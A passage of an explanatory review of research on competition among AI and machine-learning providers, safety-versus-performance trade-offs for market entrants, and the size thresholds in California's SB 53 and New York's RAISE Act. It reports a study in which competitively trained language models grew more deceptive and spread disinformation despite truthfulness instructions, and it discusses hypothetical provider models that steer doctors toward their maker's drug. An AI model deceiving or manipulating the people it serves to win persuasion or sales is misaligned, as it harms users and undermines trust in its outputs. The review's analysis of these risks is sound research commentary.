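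The networks differ in number of features as well as accuracy. AlexNet produces 4,096 features and ResNet50 produces 2,048, which might give providers that use AlexNet more room to differ from each other. This can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet18 has 512 features and still did better than VGG16, which has 4,096. The simulations show that ranking real networks by Bayes risk can give the wrong order for a competitive market. But all five networks are old image classifiers, and the paper leaves systems that generate text or images to future work.

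### Two providers, and users with nowhere to go

The effect disappears with two equal providers. The threshold is then one half, and a minority can't be larger than that, so both providers always predict the more common label. Social loss equals Bayes risk, and better information always helps.

The effect can return if one provider has a better reputation. Suppose that 70 percent of users choose the better-known provider when both are equally accurate for them. The threshold then drops to 0.3, the smaller provider's share. The paper's formula for this case gives a social loss of about 0.19 for a group with a 40 percent minority and 0.29 for a group with a 29 percent minority. But social loss with two unequal providers fell steadily when Jagadeesan and colleagues improved the information by reducing noise or adding features, so the two-provider effect depends on what improves.

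The outcome also depends on what users do when every provider is wrong for them. In the model, they pick one anyway. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, assume instead that they choose none. Two providers that both predict the common label then get only $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the users each, and one of them gains by switching whenever $\alpha$ is above one third. Under this assumption, better information can harm users even with two equal providers. In one of their experiments with two providers, every user had an accurate provider when the predictors could use only two features, but only 84 percent did when the predictors could use all the features. More features had helped users before the providers responded to each other.

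Einav and Rosenfeld also found that competition itself helps users. They started all providers on the single most accurate predictor and let them adapt. On data about criminal defendants, the share of people with an accurate provider rose by 28 percent with two providers and by 50 percent with five. Some providers became less accurate. In one market with three providers, the one with the most users was right about less than half of the population, because it had specialised in people the other two got wrong.

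### Can users tell who is right?

Jagadeesan and colleagues defend their assumption on the ground that people can try several providers. This is more convincing for a music service, where listeners soon find out whether they like what it plays, than for a model that people consult because they don't know the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models on legal questions. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A user who could always recognise the right answer would therefore have an error rate of 1.6 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for one who stuck with the best single model. Taking a majority vote would be worse still, at 15.7 percent, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

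In the music example, better information helps listeners who can't tell which service suits them and pick one at random. They get the wrong genre 47 percent of the time before the services learn about age and 33 percent afterwards. These listeners split evenly between the services whatever happens, so they don't affect what the services recommend. The average error over all listeners therefore rises only if more than about 57 percent of them can tell which service is right, which seems plausible for music but probably not for legal advice.

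Prices, which the model leaves out, could also weaken the effect. The older jazz fans go unserved because 20 percent of a group is worth less than a third of it. If a service could charge them more than 1.67 times what everyone else pays, they would become the better market. They would then get their jazz but pay extra for it, which social loss does not count.

The last major assumption is that all providers share the same features. Large AI companies mostly train their own models, so an improvement may reach one company long before the others. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave this case open. Even so, rival models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one dataset and 60 percent on another, which is about twice the rate expected by chance,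 or more. More accurate models agreed more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. These findings fit the prediction that better models become more alike, but training on similar data would produce the same pattern even without competition for users.

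### Markets for generative models

In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect among platforms that license their models. In their example, two types of user are equally common. One model scores 0.90 with the first type and 0.35 with the second, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. Two platforms adopt one model each, so the first type can get 0.90 and the second 0.80, an average of 0.85. When a third model that scores well with both types appears, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. The drop is tiny, and the example proves that a wider choice of models can hurt users but not that it often does.

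In such markets, whether a group loses out depends on its size. *Heterogeneous Data Game* (2025) describes equilibria in which every provider builds its model for one of the largest data sources and overlooks the small ones.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) showed a parallel result about fairness, that a market can be unfair even if every firm's classifier is fair. For example, suppose two banks each accept half of the qualified applicants from each of two ethnic groups. If the banks accept the same people from the first group but decide independently about the second, half of the qualified applicants in the first group can get a loan, compared with three quarters in the second.

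### Platforms that learn from their users

In the models so far, a provider's accuracy has not depended on how many users it has. But many platforms learn from their users, so popularity improves the service. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) modelled two platforms that each choose a bandit algorithm and compete for users. They asked whether competition aligns the platforms with users, meaning that users get the best service possible.

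With a single user, competition forces each platform to offer the best algorithm it can, because all the data come from that user and whichever platform has the better algorithm wins. With many users, competition guarantees much less, and the reason depends on whether the platforms share their data.

When providers keep their data separate, users can get stuck with a worse model. Suppose 100 drivers use a navigation app that picks a bad route 10 percent of the time. A rival's better algorithm would do so 5 percent of the time with data from all 100 drivers, but 50 percent of the time with data from just one. No driver gains by switching alone, so everyone stays with the worse app. Its error rate could rise to almost 50 percent before anyone had a reason to leave. A large user base can thus make up for a worse algorithm and keep out a better newcomer.

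A regulator could require the two apps to share data. The rival would then have all the data it needs from the start, and drivers would switch to it. But sharing introduces another cause of misalignment, because algorithms have to explore by trying options that may turn out badly. Suppose ten people use a restaurant app. A diner who tries an unknown restaurant loses 2 on average but gives each of the ten people information worth 1. If the app sends everyone to a different unknown restaurant, each person gains 10 in information and loses 2, for a net gain of 8. A rival with access to the same data could send its first customer only to restaurants already known to be good. That customer would gain 9 from the other diners' experiments without losing anything. Everyone has the same reason to switch, and once they all do, nobody explores and nobody gains anything.

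### Competition between misaligned AI systems

Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors are more optimistic about competition. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study providers that want to influence what a user does, rather than only to win market share. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own:

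$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\, U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

Here $u(a,y)$ is the value to the user of action $a$ when the true state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is its value to provider $i$. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is a constant. No single provider's utility function has to be close to the user's.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose two companies, A and B, each value a recovery at 1 and a sale at 2. Half of the patients recover only on A's drug and the other half only on B's. If the doctor relies on a model that always recommends A's drug, A gets 2.5 per patient on average and B gets 0.5. B would do better to release an honest model. The doctor would prefer it, and each company would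 then get 2 per patient on average.

The general proof follows the same idea. Any provider could release a perfectly aligned model, and the user would choose it if it served her better. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Therefore, if a weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's, she is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than with the aligned model, as Collina and colleagues proved.

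This is compatible with the 2023 paper, where the equivalent of a perfectly aligned model is a single provider that reaches the Bayes risk. Equal providers never do worse than that, and when their models are weak, users can do even better because some providers are right where others are wrong. Users can lose this extra benefit as models improve.

The condition on goals fails if all providers are biased in the same direction. If both drug companies would rather sell any drug than have a doctor recommend exercise, no average of their goals matches the doctor's. Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt. The best weighted average of these judgments matched those from the original prompt with 52 percent less squared error than the best single rewording did. But errors from rewording a prompt may cancel out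 more easily than the biases of companies with commercial interests. In a more realistic test, which compared nine language models with people's answers to opinion polls, weighted combinations also matched people better than any single model did.

In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues consider many users with different goals. If providers can offer each user a different model, a version of the guarantee holds for every user. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though withholding it hurts every user.

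Both papers assume that users know how well each model serves them and choose accordingly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models that were competing to persuade simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. These audiences rewarded whatever persuaded them, whereas the doctor in the drug example would have left a dishonest model for a better one.

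## Safety requirements and the entry of new AI companies

Users can benefit from competition only if new companies enter the market. The usual worry is that they can't, because an established company's users give it data, as in the navigation example, and money to train better models.

In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt described how reputational risk can instead help new companies enter the market. A famous company risks its reputation if its model threatens a user or gives out dangerous information, so it has to sacrifice some performance for safety. A little-known company risks less and can concentrate on performance, so it may match the incumbent with much less data. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version, *Safety versus performance*, in October 2025.

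### Two targets and two safety limits

The paper's market has one incumbent and one entrant. Each trains a model that turns an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, into a single output. The most useful output is $\langle \beta_1, x\rangle$ and the safest is $\langle \beta_2, x\rangle$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are lists of weights. If a company's model has weights $\beta$, its performance loss $L_1$ and safety loss $L_2$ are its average squared distances from these two targets:

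$$L_1(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\langle\beta_1,x\rangle - \langle\beta,x\rangle)^2\big], \qquad L_2(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\langle\beta_2,x\rangle - \langle\beta,x\rangle)^2\big]$$

For example, the output could be how much detail a chatbot gives when someone asks about a dangerous chemical. On a scale where the most useful answer is 1 and the safest is 0, an answer of 0.8 has a performance loss of 0.04 and a safety loss of 0.64.

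Each company labels a share $\alpha$ of its inputs with the most useful output and the rest with the safest. It then fits its weights by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the model doesn't follow individual data points too closely. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Safety training can make a model hedge too much, for instance, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance an "alignment tax".

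A company suffers reputational damage if its safety loss exceeds its limit, $\tau$. It chooses $\alpha$ and the strength of the penalty to get the best performance within that limit. All users pick the model that performs best. The market-entry threshold is the least data an entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance while meeting its own safety limit.

The incumbent's limit, $\tau_I$, is stricter than the entrant's, $\tau_E$. Jagadeesan and colleagues justify this partly by regulation, since regulators often set stricter requirements for companies that train with a lot of computing power, and partly by publicity. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer per million conversations will give 100 a day if it has 100 million conversations a day. If it has 10,000 a day, it will give one every hundred days, and perhaps nobody will notice.

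### Why infinite data may not keep rivals out

In the simplest case, the incumbent has infinite data and the entrant has no safety limit. Suppose the incumbent's limit in the chemical example is 0.64. It can label at most 80 percent of its data for performance, so its model gives answers of 0.8 and has a performance loss of 0.04. More data would not reduce this loss, because a fifth of the labels would still be for the safest answer. The entrant labels all its data for performance, so its loss falls towards zero as it collects more and reaches 0.04 with a finite amount.

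In general, let $L^*(\rho)$ be the average squared distance between the two targets, which is 1 in the example. It is proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the targets. The incumbent's performance loss is the square of the gap between $\sqrt{L^*(\rho)}$ and $\sqrt{\tau_I}$. The entrant's loss with $N$ data points shrinks like $N^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ measures how quickly data improve a model. Setting the two losses equal gives the paper's first theorem:

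$$N_E^* = \Theta\Big(\big(\sqrt{L^*(\rho)} - \sqrt{\min(\tau_I,\, L^*(\rho))}\,\big)^{-2/\nu}\Big)$$

Here $N_E^*$ is the market-entry threshold, and $\Theta$ means that the formula holds up to constant factors. The minimum covers the case where the limit is so lax that the incumbent can ignore safety. The gap is then zero, and no finite amount of data is enough for the entrant.

The threshold is very sensitive to the gap. For $\nu = 0.34$, a value the paper takes from research on language models, halving the gap multiplies the threshold by about 59. If $\nu$ were 0.5, it would multiply the threshold by only 16. In the example, relaxing the incumbent's limit from 0.64 to 0.81 would halve the gap. The incumbent could then label 90 percent of its data for performance, and its loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

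The threshold also rises as the two targets become more alike. If researchers found a way to make models safer with less effect on their usefulness, incumbents would give up less performance to stay within their limits, so they would be harder to challenge.

### Incumbents with finite data

Real incumbents have finite data. For an entrant with no safety limit, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the threshold then depends on the incumbent's data, $N_I$, in three different ways:

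$$N_E^* = \begin{cases} \Theta(N_I) & \text{if } N_I \text{ is small} \\[2pt] \Theta\Big(N_I^{\frac{1}{\nu+1}}\,\big(G_I(1-\rho)\big)^{-\frac{1}{2(\nu+1)}}\Big) & \text{if } N_I \text{ is intermediate} \\[2pt] \Theta\big(G_I^{-1/\nu}\big) & \text{if } N_I \text{ is large} \end{cases}$$

$G_I$, the squared gap from the first theorem, is the performance loss the incumbent would have even with infinite data. For $\nu = 0.34$, doubling the incumbent's data doubles the threshold in the first regime, multiplies it by about 1.7 in the second, and leaves it unchanged in the third.

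The table applies these formulas to the chemical example, with the incumbent labelling 80 percent of its data for performance. It uses 1 for every unknown constant, so only the pattern in the numbers is meaningful.

| Incumbent's data points | Data points the entrant needs | Entrant's data as a share of the incumbent's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 32% |
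| 100,000 | 12,900 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 12,900 | 1.3% |

When the incumbent has little data, most of its error comes from that shortage rather than from its safety labels. The entrant then gains no real advantage from being free to ignore safety, and it needs about as much data as the incumbent.

As data grows, the incumbent's mixed labels slow its improvement. Suppose the best-performing answer is 1, the safest is 0, and the incumbent labels 10 percent of its data with the safest answer. A model that followed each label closely would answer 0 about a tenth of the time, for an average performance loss of 0.1. A model that blended the labels would answer 0.9 every time, for a loss of only 0.01. To blend them, the incumbent must penalize large weights more strongly, which also blurs real differences between inputs. Its loss therefore falls more slowly, like $N^{-0.25}$ instead of $N^{-0.34}$,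 and the entrant benefits more from each extra data point. Eventually the incumbent's loss approaches the minimum its safety limit allows, and more data barely helps.

The paper calls the middle regime "somewhat restricted" because the ratio of its upper end to its lower end is bounded. The ratio depends on the safety limit. For $\nu = 0.34$, it is about 15 if the incumbent labels half of its data for performance, and about 8,700 if it labels 90 percent. Nobody knows the constants, so the theorem can't be used to place a real company in one of the regimes.

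### Entrants with a safety limit

An entrant with a safety limit can still match an incumbent with infinite data, as long as the entrant's limit is strictly weaker. With the same constants as in the table, an entrant with no limit needs 12,900 data points. An entrant whose limit lets it label 90 percent of its data for performance needs about 100,000, and one at 85 percent needs about 1.3 million. No finite amount is enough at 80 percent, which is the incumbent's limit.

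The threshold depends on $D$, the difference between the performance losses the two companies would have with infinite data. For $\nu = 0.34$, halving $D$ multiplies the threshold by about 8 when $D$ is large and by about 15 when it is small. An even steeper regime exists only if $\nu$ is greater than 1, so it can't occur at 0.34, although the paper suggests that the growth could become even steeper for language models.

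The main theorems measure a company's safety as if it had infinite data, even when it doesn't. In an appendix, Jagadeesan and colleagues measure safety using the company's actual amount of data. The first theorem stays the same, and under an extra condition they obtain a looser upper limit on the threshold for an incumbent with finite data. The theorems also use an approximation of the companies' losses, and the paper does not bound the approximation error.

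### The cost of easier entry

The results suggest that regulators could encourage entry by scrutinising dominant companies more closely than small ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that this has a drawback, because small companies enter the market by exploiting their freedom to commit more safety violations. In the preprint, they concluded that this "leads to a race to the bottom for safety", but in the journal version they say only that it may.

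In the chemical example, the incumbent's safety loss is 0.64 and the unrestricted entrant's is about 1. Users choose by performance alone, so they all switch to the less safe entrant as soon as it performs better. In another model, described by UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn also suggest that companies racing to develop AI may neglect safety.

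The entrant's success might not last. Once it has most of the users, it will presumably face as much public scrutiny as the incumbent did. If an entrant with 12,900 data points had to meet the incumbent's limit, its performance loss would rise from 0.04 to about 0.06, by the same rough calculation. Users would then go back to the old incumbent, unless the entrant had collected much more data by then. The paper covers only entry, not whether the entrant survives afterward.

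Several other simplifications affect the result, though not all in the same direction. Some users care about safety itself, which would make an unsafe entrant less attractive. Users also want different things, so an entrant could specialise in a group that the incumbent serves badly. The model also excludes price competition. In practice, an entrant could offer a worse AI system for less money, and the incumbent could respond with a cheap system of its own.

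Data are also the only scarce resource in the model. A real entrant needs chips, the money to buy them, and a way to reach customers who may already have a rival's assistant on their phones. Safety work also has fixed costs. A team that tests models for dangerous behaviour costs about the same whether the company has a million users or a hundred million, so a requirement that applied equally to all companies would be a greater burden on smaller ones. In the model, a safety requirement helps entrants only if it is stricter for the incumbent, so the paper's result doesn't mean that safety requirements help entrants in general.

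Incumbents may also try to keep rivals out, which the incumbent in this model never does. *Prediction Competition* studies a market where the incumbent chooses its model first and a challenger then decides whether to enter. The incumbent can deter the challenger by spending more on data than it otherwise would, creating a monopoly even though competition would create more value. A stricter safety limit on the incumbent would make this strategy less effective, because extra data stop raising the market-entry threshold in the third regime.

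The trade-off between safety and performance is an assumption. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect similar results for privacy and for safety in the worst cases, but not for every goal. For example, if the goal is to serve every group of users accurately, a single model might do this perfectly. An incumbent with infinite data could then meet a strict requirement without losing any performance, and keep all its users.

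The paper contains no data. It uses linear regression mainly because researchers have found that regression with a single target reproduces how language models improve with more data. No one has tested whether this also holds for regression with two conflicting targets, and the paper leaves the question to future work. One could test this by training language models on different mixtures of helpful and harmless examples and checking whether performance improves more slowly with data when the mixture contains more harmless examples.

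### Size thresholds in California and New York

The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California bill, SB 1047, as evidence that large companies face stricter rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill's successor, SB 53, as much narrower and focused on transparency.

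SB 53 treats companies differently by size. Only large developers, with at least $500 million in revenue, have to write detailed safety frameworks (MultiState, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The smaller of these developers must still publish transparency reports, while companies that only build on other developers' models are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

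New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but lawmakers replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change brings the law closer to the paper's assumption. An entrant trying to match the leading models may need as much computing power as the incumbents, so a test based on computing power could give them all the same duties. A revenue test gives the entrant lighter duties until its revenue reaches the threshold.

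However, these duties differ from the safety limits in the paper. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. None of these directly requires a company to give up performance, though they could lead it to do so indirectly, since a company that has to report failures has more reason to prevent them. But if a large developer can comply just by writing documents, its model performs as well as before and the entrant gains little. SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, which could help entrants without letting them be less safe.

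The strongest objection to lighter duties for entrants concerns catastrophic risks, the main target of SB 53. The law covers incidents that injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An entrant that has reached the market-entry threshold performs at least as well as the incumbent. If more capable models are more dangerous, the entrant's model could be at least as dangerous as the incumbent's, despite having a weaker safety limit. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the text of SB 53 (2025), which states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. The revenue tests in both states also use the previous year's revenue, so a company that grows quickly could overtake the incumbents before the stricter duties apply to it.
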